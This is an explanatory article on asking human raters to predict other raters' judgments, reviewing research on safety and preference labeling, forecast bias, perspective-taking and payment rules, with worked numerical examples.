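# Asking human raters to predict other raters' judgments to improve safety and preference labels

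## What does it mean to ask raters to predict other raters, and what could it improve?

Developers of AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater reads a chatbot's reply or looks at a generated image and answers a question about it, such as whether it is harmful or which of two outputs is better. The question is nearly always about the rater's own judgment. Raters can also be asked to predict how other people will answer, a kind of question that researchers in economics and psychology have long worked with. The prediction is called a forecast, and the people whose answers are being predicted are the reference population. They may be the other raters on the job, the adults of a country or the members of one political party.

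Raters' predictions of other raters' judgments may carry information that their own judgments lack. A rater who knows something unusual often also knows that it is unusual, and a vote count leaves out that second piece of knowledge. It is somewhat unclear whether this benefit extends to safety work, because much of the evidence comes from quizzes, price estimates and opinion surveys.

### From a rater's click to a trained model

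A safety label is a judgment of whether an item is harmful, or how harmful it is. A preference label is a judgment of which of two or more responses is best. Two public datasets from NVIDIA show how developers handle each kind of label.

In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had 12 raters label prompts and chatbot replies for safety, with at least three raters per item. Raters could mark an item as safe, choose from a list of hazards (violence, self-harm, privacy and so on), or pick "needs caution" for unclear cases. Agreement between raters was about 74%. The researchers then reduced the answers to safe or unsafe by majority vote. When the majority found a conversation unsafe, the researchers used three language models to determine whether the reply was harmful or only the request. When the majority found it safe, the label had no further check except an audit of 10–15% of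 each batch. The researchers used the resulting data to train a safety classifier, a model that sorts prompts and replies into safe and unsafe so that a chatbot's operator can block the unsafe ones.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected preference labels on a larger scale for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of replies, with three to five raters per pair, and the finished dataset contains about 40,000 pairs. Each rater scored the pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to a whole number. If four raters like a reply and a fifth spots a factual error in it, this filter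 will almost certainly discard the fifth rating.

Preference labels feed a reward model, which learns to give each response a score. The developer then trains a chatbot to produce responses that score well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the usual link between choices and scores, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

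exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

When 70% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At 90% the gap grows to about 2.2. The split among raters therefore affects the reward model's scores, and a team that merges the votes into a single winner before training discards that information. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some teams ask raters for graded preferences and still reduce them to a binary signal.

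Three to five raters per item is common practice. According to Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dataset builders commonly merge the raters' answers before release, which erases the disagreement. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations. The raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. Three raters drawn at random for an evenly split conversation will all agree one time in four by chance, making the item look settled.

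AI models now do some of this rating too. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set, used five language models to label its items and required at least four of them to agree. Ten people checked each item in a sample. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of the preference data behind their latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

### Why raters disagree

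*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement over safety labels to three sources: raters misunderstand the task or make mistakes, the policy is ambiguous, or raters hold different values. Unequal knowledge is worth adding as a fourth, because in theory the case for asking raters to predict each other's judgments looks strongest when some raters know more than others.

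Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when a tired rater clicks "safe" without reading to the end. Liu and colleagues model such a rater as flipping a coin. If 20% of raters do this, an item that every careful rater considers safe will still get about 10% "unsafe" votes, so carelessness alone can produce a small minority of votes. The share of careless raters depends on the pool and the task. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a study of vaguely worded policies, 7% of respondents failed at least one attention check, a planted question that shows whether someone is reading. Staying consistent over time is harder than passing such a check. Of the 19 raters who took part in both rounds of the study by Aroyo and colleagues, four months apart, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. Some of that is surely carelessness, and some may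 be honest doubt about hard items.

Raters who are all paying attention can still disagree when an item is ambiguous. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy against "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether a reply may quote such language for teaching. Raters may also disagree about what they are rating. When shown a harmful request and a polite refusal, one rater may judge the whole exchange while another judges only the reply.

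Raters also differ in what they know. A nurse may notice that two medicines in a chatbot's answer should not be taken together, while most people see a helpful paragraph. The nurse is part of an informed minority, the few raters who know a relevant fact that most do not. In practice, it can be hard to separate the effects of knowledge from those of conviction. *Whose truth is it anyway?* reports a preregistered experiment in the Netherlands, with a close replication in the United States, which found that raters' political knowledge and ideology can both affect how they label political stances.

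Finally, raters differ in their values and in their exposure to harm. A joke about an ethnic group may seem mild to most raters but degrading to members of that group, because they live with its consequences. Such raters are an affected minority. In the chatbot study by Aroyo and colleagues, women's ratings resembled one another and differed significantly from men's, and raters in the United States agreed with each other more than raters in India did.

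Oesterling and colleagues recommend a different response to each cause of disagreement: quality control for botched tasks, clearer wording for ambiguous policies, and deliberation where values differ. A majority vote can't show which response is needed, because any of these causes can produce the same 70–30 split.

### A wrong dose for a child

Take a constructed example, with invented numbers. A parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a small child, and the chatbot replies, fluently and politely, with a dose that is wrong and dangerous. One hundred raters see the exchange. Their screen shows two questions:

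1. Is this reply safe or unsafe? (safe / unsafe)
2. What percentage of the other raters do you think will answer "unsafe"? (0–100)

The wording follows a quiz on American state capitals in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017). Participants marked a statement as more likely true or false, then estimated what percentage of other people had thought it true. The extra question need not take long. In a general-knowledge quiz by the same team, participants took 17 seconds on average to give an answer, their confidence in it and a prediction of others' answers. A safety item with a long conversation would take longer, but raters would spend most of that time reading.

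Thirty of the 100 raters answer "unsafe", and they forecast that 35% of raters will do the same. The other 70 answer "safe" and forecast that only 10% will answer "unsafe". The 30 may know the correct dose, or know enough to be suspicious, and realize that many people do not. The 70 probably see nothing wrong and cannot think why more than a few people would object. Averaged over all 100 raters, the forecast for "unsafe" is 0.30 × 35% + 0.70 × 10% = 17.5%, which is below the actual share of 30%.

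Majority vote labels the reply "safe", and adding more raters would not help. A panel of three drawn from this crowd reaches the correct verdict about one time in five, a panel of five about one time in six, and the full hundred never. In roughly a third of the three-person panels nobody objects, so the labels would show no disagreement.

One way a developer can use the forecasts is as the label, in place of the raters' own judgments. *Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024) tested this with 1,590 Democrats and Republicans, on the reasoning that partisans may differ less in what they expect other people to think than in what they think themselves. In the dosing case, replacing the votes with forecasts moves the label further from the truth, from 30% unsafe to 17.5% unsafe.

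Another option is to keep the votes and use the forecasts to correct them. The "surprisingly popular" method of Prelec and colleagues picks the answer whose share of the votes exceeds the share that raters forecast for it. Here, 30% of raters voted "unsafe" and the forecast was 17.5%, so the method correctly labels the dangerous reply "unsafe" even though most raters missed the error.

Forecasts can also help set raters' pay. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed earlier, in 2004, rewards accurate forecasts and answers that turn out to be more common than forecast. It is meant to give raters a reason to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. The payment rule by itself doesn't change how votes are counted. If all 100 raters in the example were already honest, a developer who paid them this way and then took the majority answer would still label the reply "safe".

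In a related approach, called perspective-taking, raters judge the item as another person or group would, for instance as the parent of a sick child. They give a judgment instead of a percentage, but it rests on a guess about what others think, as a forecast does.

Some of these ideas have reached practitioners. Manning's textbook chapter *Advanced data annotation and augmentation* has sections on asking annotators for their expectations and on the truth serum, both under subjective tasks.

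### What would make a label better?

Improvement is easy to define in the dosing example because there is a correct dose for the label to reflect. Much of what raters judge has no correct answer, and people can mean at least four things by "better labels."

A label can be factually correct, as "unsafe" is for the dosing item, because the dose is dangerous regardless of what anyone thinks. It can instead be close to the population's average view, in which case the correct label for that item is "30% unsafe", provided that the 100 raters resemble that population. It can be honest, meaning that the rater chose the label they believe is right. It can also reflect the interests of the people who would be harmed, even when they are few.

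Even a single project may use more than one standard for judging raters. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) uses two proxies for the true severity of a harmful item: the judgment of trained raters who apply detailed guidelines, and the collective judgment of a varied crowd. A rater can match one closely and the other poorly. Agreement among raters is a poor substitute for both, in part because discarding disputed data raises it. Wang and colleagues report a very high agreement score for their preference data, 0.89 where 1 is perfect, and attribute it partly to filtering out outlying ratings and contested pairs.

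The four aims diverge when the crowd is wrong, or is divided about something other than facts. Correcting the dosing vote to "unsafe" makes the label more accurate, but it hides the fact that 70 of 100 people consider the reply safe, which is a loss for a researcher who wants to learn how the public sees such replies. When raters compare two poems, there may be no fact for a correction to recover, and an answer that is more popular than raters predicted may only mean that they underestimated how common a taste is.

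Honest labels can also be inaccurate. The 70 raters who click "safe" are sincere but wrong. A rater who privately thinks the reply is fine, but clicks "unsafe" because medical topics usually call for it, misreports their judgment but makes the label more accurate. A payment rule that stopped this would make the data more honest but, on this item, less accurate.

Giving extra weight to the people harmed can conflict with the other aims. Suppose eight raters in 100 share a disability, and all eight find a joke about it degrading while the other 92 do not. An accurate average is 8% unsafe, which any majority rule turns into "safe". A developer who gives the eight extra weight departs from the average on purpose. In the dosing case, the same policy might give extra weight to parents of small children, because the error threatens their families. But a parent who doesn't know the right dose is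 no more likely than anyone else to notice the error.

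## Can a rater's forecast of the group replace the rater's own judgment?

In the dosing example, replacing votes with forecasts moved the label further from the truth. If a developer instead wants to know how a population would answer, the votes of three to five raters reveal very little. Three votes can only give an estimate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% unsafe. A forecast is one person's guess about the whole population, so even a single rater can answer 30%.

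However, most raters' forecasts may be wrong in the same direction. As a developer adds randomly chosen raters, the average vote approaches the true share of the population that would vote that way, but the average forecast approaches what raters expect on average, including any shared error. Forecasts with such an error can therefore be better than votes only up to some number of raters, and their practical value depends on how large that number is.

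### Judging whether a statement is an argument

In *Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation*, Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm tried replacing raters' own judgments with their forecasts of the group's judgments in two survey experiments with 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans from the United States. The raters read short political statements and used a definition with examples to decide whether each was an argument. They answered on a slider from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument). Raters didn't have to agree with a statement to call it an argument, since someone who favors gun control can still recognize an argument against it. In that respect the task resembles safety labeling, where raters should apply a written policy but their own views affect how they apply it.

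The researchers piloted 14 texts from an online debating site, kept six that Democrats and Republicans judged differently, and based their main results on the four with the largest partisan gaps. Two of the four express a Democratic position (for a higher minimum wage, against the death penalty) and two a Republican one (against abortion, against gun control). Randomly chosen statements would presumably have shown smaller gaps, leaving less for forecasts to remove.

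In Experiment 1, 641 Democrats and 619 Republicans first judged all six statements. They then predicted the average answer of about 1,000 participants, half from each party, who had received the same instructions. They gave a lower and an upper bound for each statement, and the researchers used the midpoint as the forecast. The parties differed clearly in their own judgments but hardly at all in their forecasts. On one pair of statements, the gap between the party medians was 0.15 for judgments and 0.02 for forecasts. On the other pair, it was 0.14 for judgments and 0.01 for forecasts.

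Experiment 2, with 169 Democrats and 161 Republicans, looked at what goes into such a forecast. A rater who forecasts an overall average of 0.6 may expect both parties to average about 0.6, or one to average 0.8 and the other 0.4. The raters in this experiment therefore gave two intervals per statement, one for each party's average answer, and the researchers took the midpoint of the two forecasts. Again the parties differed less in their forecasts than in their own judgments.

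However, a smaller gap is weak evidence of a better label. If every rater had left the slider at 0.5 every time, the gap would have disappeared, but the labels would have contained no information. The important test is whether the forecasts are close to the population's actual average. The experiments also don't show how people forecast when they haven't first been asked for their own judgment, which a developer would need to know to replace one question with the other.

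### A bonus for narrow intervals

Half of the raters in Experiment 1 could earn a bonus for a good forecast. The payment rule comes from Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, who designed it for questions such as next month's oil price. Suppose the rater gives the bounds L and U on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the interval has width W = U − L, and the true value turns out to be x. Then

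bonus = (1 − W)^g if x lies between L and U, and 0 otherwise.

Here g sets how heavily the rule penalizes a wide interval. Jakobsen and colleagues used the simplest version, g = 1. If the average falls inside the interval, a rater who answers "0.5 to 0.7" gets 80% of the maximum and one who answers "0.3 to 0.9" gets 40%. A rater who gives the whole scale to be safe gets nothing.

The rule gives raters a reason to cover the values they find most likely and leave out the rest. It also guarantees a minimum of confidence. Let P(W) be the probability, in the rater's own mind, that the best interval of width W contains the true value. With g = 1 the rater's expected bonus is (1 − W) × P(W). At the best width, the gain from widening the interval slightly just balances the loss:

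(1 − W) × P′(W) = P(W),

where P′(W) is the rate at which widening adds probability. That rate can only fall as the interval grows, because the rater has already covered the likeliest values. Widening all the way to the full scale would therefore add at most (1 − W) × P′(W), which equals P(W). The full scale has probability 1, so 1 is at most 2 × P(W), and P(W) is at least one half. A rater who maximizes the expected bonus thus gives an interval that they think is at least 50% likely to be right. According to Schlag and van der Weele, the guarantee also holds for cautious raters, who tend to choose wider intervals. It does assume that the rater's beliefs have a single peak.

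The bonus made no significant difference to forecasts on the Democratic statements (p = 0.07) or the Republican ones (p = 0.88). Unpaid raters had read only that their interval should be as narrow as possible while still wide enough to feel confident about. The instructions tied the bonus to the true average answer, but the paper's formula defines x as the average midpoint of the raters' intervals, which would reward predicting other raters' forecasts. This discrepancy probably didn't affect the forecasts, since raters could act only on what they had read.

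*Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports a similar finding about paying for forecasts online. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several elaborate payment schemes with simply asking people what they believed, and the schemes' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. A developer could probably start without a bonus, at least for short tasks like this one, but participants who forecast six answers in a survey may behave differently from raters on their four-hundredth item of the day.

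### When do own judgments overtake forecasts?

Labeling projects rarely have a thousand raters per item, so Jakobsen and colleagues simulated smaller panels. They drew between 1 and 50 raters at random, 1,000 times for each panel size, and measured how far the panel's average fell from the average of all participants. With fewer than 19 raters, forecasts came closer to the population's average judgment than the raters' own judgments did. When every rater in the panel belonged to the same party, this held up to about 40 raters. Both figures are far above the three to five raters usual for safety and preference labels.

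Forecasts lose their advantage in larger panels because they cluster near the middle of the scale. Statements with a true average near 0.7 received average forecasts below 0.6. The interval format may contribute a little, since an interval 0.3 wide cannot have a midpoint above 0.85. But that limit doesn't explain forecasts below 0.6, so most of the error must come from how people imagine others' judgments.

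A short derivation shows how this error sets the break-even point. Let s² be the variance of raters' own judgments, t² the variance of their forecasts, and b the forecast bias, meaning the distance between the average forecast and the population's true average. If a developer draws n raters at random, the expected squared errors of the two averages are

own judgments: s²/n

forecasts: b² + t²/n.

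More raters shrink s²/n and t²/n toward zero but leave b² untouched. Setting the second error below the first and rearranging, forecasts are more accurate as long as

n < (s² − t²)/b².

In the dosing example, the true share of "unsafe" votes is 30%, so a vote (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average forecast is 17.5%, a bias of 0.125. If the raters who answer "unsafe" all forecast 35% and the others all forecast 10%, the forecasts have a variance of about 0.013. Dividing the difference between the variances by the squared bias gives the break-even point, (0.21 − 0.013)/0.0156, which is between 12 and 13 raters. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for panels drawn from a large population that splits the same way.

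| Raters in the panel | Typical error of the votes | Typical error of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 17 points |
| 3 | 26 points | 14 points |
| 5 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 12 | 13 points | 13 points |
| 30 | 8 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 13 points |

With three raters, forecasts nearly halve the error in estimating what the population thinks, but with 100 raters they more than double it.

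Applying the same formula to the averages and spreads that Jakobsen and colleagues report gives a break-even point of roughly 6 raters for the two Democratic statements and thousands for the two Republican statements. Pooling all four gives about 16, close to the 19 in the simulation. Judgments on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so a break-even point in the thousands means that the forecast bias for the Republican statements was below 0.02. The raters may have understood how people would judge these statements, or the true average may have happened to lie where forecasts tend to cluster anyway.

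These figures are rough because the paper reports each person's average over two statements. Averaging makes judgments and forecasts look less variable than they are for a single statement, which probably lowers the estimated break-even point. It can also hide bias. If raters forecast too high on one Republican statement and too low on the other, the errors would cancel, and the break-even point would look very high even though the forecasts were inaccurate for both.

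A one-sided pool changes the calculation because own judgments then have a bias too. If d is the distance between the pool's average judgment and the population's, forecasts are more accurate as long as

n < (s² − t²)/(b² − d²),

and for panels of any size once d is as large as b (provided that forecasts vary less than judgments). With a party gap of about 0.15, the average in a pool of only Democrats or only Republicans would be off by roughly half of that, 0.07 or so. If the forecast bias is 0.10, this halves the denominator and doubles the break-even point, which fits the rise from 19 raters to about 40. Forecasts seem most useful, then, to a developer whose raters all come from one country or one side of politics but whose product will serve everyone. That depends on these raters forecasting the wider population about as well as a mixed group would.

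The formula also suggests that using forecasts would reduce accuracy on items that nearly everyone judges alike. Suppose 95% of people consider an item unsafe, but raters' forecasts lean toward the middle, averaging 80% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Votes hardly vary on such an item, so the break-even point drops to about one rater. A developer would therefore want forecasts mainly for contested items, but it is hard to know which items are contested before collecting some votes.

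### Ticking boxes on behalf of other people

The wording of the question can matter as much as the number of raters. In *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2019) compared eight ways of asking about the same 40 photographs of faces, chosen because earlier viewers had disagreed about the emotion. The 1,960 raters placed each expression on a five-step scale from negative to positive. The aim was to recover the full spread of answers that 50 other people had given when each picked a single label.

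The eight formats combined four levels of detail with two points of view. Raters could pick one label, tick every plausible label, rank the plausible labels, or divide 100 tokens among them. Each rater used only one format, and either answered for themselves or estimated what other raters would choose. Chung and colleagues scored the results by how much weight would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn the estimated distribution into the real one.

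In the best format, raters ticked every label they expected others to choose. Six of these answers beat ten ordinary single-label answers and took 21.4% less total working time. Raters who ticked every label they themselves found plausible came fairly close. Eight of their answers beat the same ten but saved only 3.2% of the time.

Asking raters for the one label that most others would choose brought no gain over asking for their own label. This makes sense because the majority label hides disagreement. If 60% of people see a face as neutral, 40% see it as negative, and every rater knows these percentages, all of them will answer "neutral" and the data will not show the minority view. A safety question such as "Would most raters call this reply unsafe?" has the same defect, which gets worse as raters forecast more accurately. Asking what percentage of raters would call the reply unsafe avoids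 this problem.

Chung and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from asking about others by giving every format the same total working time, equal to four ordinary answers. Both formats that let raters tick several labels beat the single-label formats. Whether raters gave their own answers or estimated others' had no significant effect, either overall or at any level of detail. With ten or more answers per image, most of the differences between formats also disappeared. Chung and colleagues still recommend asking raters to estimate others' answers, but their data support letting raters tick several labels much more strongly than asking about others.

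Raters who divided 100 tokens among the labels could in principle have reproduced the real spread exactly, but this method did worse than ticking boxes. They concentrated their tokens on a few labels whether the face was clear or ambiguous, so they seem to have expected too much agreement. In the study of Democrats and Republicans, people placed the group's average too close to the middle of the scale. These errors concern different quantities, but both suggest that raters know more about which answers others will give than about how common each answer will be.

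Chung and colleagues expect the approach to work when people disagree because the item is ambiguous. They expect estimates of others to be less reliable when disagreement comes from raters' personal biases or unequal knowledge, because a strong view is hard to set aside and a layperson cannot guess what a specialist would notice. This limitation applies to much safety labeling, including the dosing item.

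### Training a model on the answers

None of this shows whether a model learns better from such labels. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) tested this by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. A soft label spreads probability over several answers, for instance 70% truck and 20% automobile, while an ordinary label names only one. Earlier researchers had built soft labels for CIFAR-10 by collecting a single answer from each of about 51 people per image.

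Collins and colleagues wanted similar labels from about six people. Their 248 raters named the most probable category and gave it a percentage, could do the same for a second category, and ticked every category the image definitely did not show. They were also told to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, so their answers mix their own uncertainty with a forecast of other people's responses. Since the study had no comparison group without that instruction, its results can't be attributed specifically to forecasting.

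Models learned about equally well from the six-person and 51-person labels. Collins and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the spread of human answers on images it had not seen, using a loss for which lower is better. Models trained on the six-person labels scored 1.37 and those trained on the 51-person labels scored 1.33, a difference within the margin of error. Models trained on ordinary one-answer labels scored 2.03. When the researchers limited both methods to one or two raters per image, the richer answers produced clearly better models on nearly every measure.

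Much of this advantage disappears when rating time is counted. A rater needed a median of 32 seconds for the detailed answer and about 1.8 seconds for the single one, so six detailed answers take about 192 seconds per image, against 92 seconds for 51 quick ones. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their labels are more efficient by this measure. When they discarded the percentages and kept only the two most likely categories, the loss rose from 1.28 to 1.30 under a slightly different training procedure, again within the margin of error. They estimate that collecting only those two categories from six raters would take 77 seconds. They read the comparison as evidence that percentages help, but it fits at least as well with the success of plain checkboxes in the study of faces.

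The time comparison would be different for safety items. A person recognizes a frog in under two seconds, so any further question multiplies the time needed. Reading a long conversation can take minutes, so one more question adds proportionally less. It may then be cheaper to ask each rater an extra question than to hire another rater, who must read the whole conversation.

### Forecasts of what other people find toxic

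Safety datasets already contain a kind of forecast, though it usually isn't called one. In *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), ten expert raters used a definition of a toxic comment as one "likely to make people leave a discussion", which required them to predict how other people would react. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), 828 raters scored posts from 1 to 5 for how toxic each post would be to the identity group it targeted. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) asked raters how offensive a post seemed "to you" and how offensive it could seem "to anyone". The two answers correlated at 0.86 overall and at 0.70 for vulgar posts, and the paper averaged them into one score. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show whether a rater was offended or only expected that someone might be.

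*Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this substitution on safety labels. The study used 120 online comments, half aimed at women and half at men. To establish each group's views, 274 women and 272 men first gave their own judgments, with at least 50 women and 50 men rating each comment. A separate set of 258 people then estimated what percentage of women, or of men, would rate a comment as toxic or very toxic. Unlike the participants in the study of political statements, they did not first give their own judgment.

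When answers from every group cost the same, forecasts often gave worse estimates than direct judgments. Duan and colleagues found that forecasts had less variance but more bias, the same pattern that the break-even formula describes. The encouraging result for political statements therefore does not fully carry over to toxicity. Forecasts compare slightly worse still at the prices the study paid, because participants received $1.20 for judging 24 comments and $1.60 for forecasting others' reactions to 24, while the analysis priced answers only by who gave them.

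Forecasts did better when members of the target group were expensive to reach and the budget was small. Suppose that a forecast from anyone costs one unit and a direct judgment from the target group costs c units. With a budget of B units, forecasts are more accurate as long as

B < (c × s² − t²)/b².

Suppose 30% of a group finds a comment toxic, and raters' forecasts of that share have a bias of 15 points and a standard deviation of 20 points. If a forecast and a direct judgment each cost one unit, forecasts give the more accurate estimate up to a budget of about 7 units. If a direct judgment costs five units, forecasts are more accurate up to about 44 units, which would buy only eight or nine direct judgments. A developer faces this kind of price gap when it needs the views of a small community that few raters on the usual platforms belong to. But it should be wary of relying on outsiders'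 forecasts, which can be seriously wrong about the comments that hurt that community most even if their average error is low.

Duan and colleagues improved on plain forecasts in two ways. Outsiders' estimates were better when they forecast for women and men side by side, which may have prompted them to think about how the groups differ. On a limited budget, the best estimates came from combining many cheap forecasts by outsiders with a few direct judgments from the target group, used to calibrate the forecasts. Calibration is worth the expense because it reduces b, the only part of the error that more forecasts cannot reduce.

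Language models may soon be an alternative to outsiders for forecasting a group's judgments. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares how well people and language models estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, without seeing any of the group's answers. If a model did this as well as human raters, developers would have much less reason to pay people for forecasts, but they would still need direct judgments from the group to check that the model's forecasts were as good.

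## How well do people predict others, and do perspective-taking prompts help?

The forecast bias that adding raters cannot remove has several known causes. Psychologists have documented the mistakes people make about each other's opinions and tested whether imagining another person's viewpoint corrects them.

### Four ways to misjudge a crowd

False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Eat at Joe's", and then to estimate how many other students would agree to do so. Students who said yes expected about 62% to agree, while those who said no expected about a third to.

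In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but believe most others hold a different one. Princeton students surveyed in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (Prentice and Miller, 1993) were on average less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student was. Raters could make a similar mistake if each privately finds a crude joke harmless but assumes the others are stricter.

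People also exaggerate the views of opposing groups. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (1995), Robinson, Keltner, Ward and Ross asked people on both sides of the abortion debate to give their own views and predict how each side would answer. The two sides differed, but by less than either side expected. This error may cancel out in a forecast of the overall average, but separate forecasts for each party, like those Jakobsen and colleagues collected, can reveal it.

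Finally, people tend to believe that media affect others more than themselves, which Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. In one of his small surveys, graduate students tended to think that a campaign theme in a race for governor of New York had swayed the state's voters more than it would have swayed the students themselves. A rater who thinks "this wouldn't bother me, but it would bother other people" is making a closely related judgment.

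False consensus distorts the average forecast least in a mixed pool, where raters' errors can offset each other. Suppose half the raters call an item unsafe and predict that 60% of raters will agree, while the other half call it safe and predict that 40% will call it unsafe. Both halves are wrong, but their average forecast of 50% is correct. If everyone also overestimates how strict others are, the two forecasts might rise to 70% and 50%, making the average 10 points too high.

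### When projecting is reasonable

A rater who knows little about the other raters can still treat their own reaction as evidence about them. Dawes (1989) argued in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* that this is sound reasoning. Suppose a rater initially considers every share of "unsafe" votes from 0% to 100% equally likely. Their best estimate of the share then rises from one half to two thirds if they answer "unsafe" themselves, and falls to one third if they answer "safe". Two sensible raters' estimates can therefore differ by 33 points just because the raters reacted differently.

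Most raters know more than that. Let k stand for how much they know, measured as the number of other people's answers that their experience is worth, and let m be the share of "unsafe" answers they expected before seeing the item. Their forecasts should then be

after voting "unsafe": (k × m + 1)/(k + 1)

after voting "safe": (k × m)/(k + 1).

The two groups' forecasts differ by 1/(k + 1), which shrinks as raters learn more about each other. In the dosing example, the groups forecast 35% and 10%, a difference of 25 points. These forecasts fit raters whose experience is worth three earlier answers (k = 3) and who expected about 13% "unsafe" votes before reading the reply.

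If p is the true share of "unsafe" votes, the average forecast of the whole pool is (k × m + p)/(k + 1). It misses the truth by

k/(k + 1) × (m − p).

With the dosing numbers, this is three quarters of (13.3% − 30%), or −12.5 points, which is the whole forecast bias. So the bias comes from what raters expected beforehand, and projection reduces it. Raters who projected completely would each forecast either 0% or 100%, and the average of their forecasts would equal the vote share. Persuading raters not to project may make each forecast less extreme but the average forecast less accurate.

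People seem to project more than this argument allows. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994), Krueger and Clement found that people gave their own answer more weight than another person's, and that teaching them about the bias did not remove it. The bias persisted even when they learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. With that much information, a person's own answer should move the forecast by less than five percentage points.

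### Twenty-five experiments on imagining another's viewpoint

Perspective-taking prompts are meant to make people rely less on their own view. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments to test whether the prompts make people more accurate. In the basic design, all participants took a test of how well they understood another person, but only some were first told to put themselves in that person's shoes. Every test had a correct answer. Participants read emotions from faces, eyes or body postures, told real smiles from fake ones, judged whether someone was lying, or predicted which activities, films or jokes their partner would like.

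In these experiments, instructing people to take another person's perspective did not consistently improve their accuracy. If anything, it made them slightly less accurate overall, and in some experiments significantly so. Participants reported trying harder, took longer to answer and were occasionally more confident. They also relied less on their own views, as intended, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. These results make the instruction unattractive for a labeling project.

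Most people would not have predicted the result. Eyal and colleagues described one of eight such tests to each of 336 online workers and asked which group would do better. About 68% picked the people told to take the other person's perspective, 16% picked the control group and 16% expected no difference.

Earlier studies may have looked more encouraging because of their topics. If researchers study only issues on which Republicans and Democrats are known to disagree, anything that stops people from projecting their own views will make their predictions more accurate, even if they learn nothing about the other party. Where people agree, a perspective-taking prompt can make predictions worse. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming that the spouse shared their own. A fair test needs a mix of topics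 on which people agree and disagree, so that participants have to work out which is which. Jakobsen and colleagues did not choose such a mix of political statements.

In the last of the 25 experiments, people who could talk to the other person predicted that person's answers more accurately, but those who only imagined the person's perspective did not. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people infer what others think and feel, likewise concludes that perspective taking probably helps only in very specific circumstances and that asking the person works in more situations.

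These experiments are stronger evidence against asking raters to "imagine you are this user" than against asking them "what percentage of raters will say unsafe?" Most of the experiments concerned one person's feelings or preferences, which can be idiosyncratic. Someone who cannot guess which film their partner will pick may still have a fair idea of what share of adults enjoy horror films.

### Disagreeing with oneself

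Imagining another person's answer can still improve a person's own estimate. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2022) reports five preregistered experiments with more than 6,000 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants estimated an unknown quantity, then estimated it again as someone they often disagree with would. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than when people guessed twice as themselves, or when they made the second guess as someone they usually agree with would.

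This works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the correct answer is 100 and a person guesses first 130 and then 90, the average is 110, closer than the first guess. More generally, if both guesses have an average squared error of v, and the correlation between their errors is r, the average of the two has a squared error of

v × (1 + r)/2.

People who guess again tend to repeat their first error, so r stays close to 1 and they gain little. Imagining a person who disagrees lowers r. The imagined answer doesn't have to resemble a real opponent's, as long as it is different and not much worse, so the result is compatible with the failures Eyal and colleagues found.

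A developer could use this method when raters estimate something with a correct value, such as the number of factual errors in a long reply. It is less obviously useful for a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", because averaging two opposite answers only gives a tie. If the question is how offensive people find a joke, the imagined opponent's answer can't replace answers from actual people.

### "Any other people": the Google image study

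The largest body of evidence from safety labeling comes from Google. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The prompts came from an earlier public contest to find innocent-looking requests that lead to harmful images. The researchers favored images on which trained safety raters had disagreed. Of the 1,000 images, 450 concerned bias, 300 sexual content and 250 violence.

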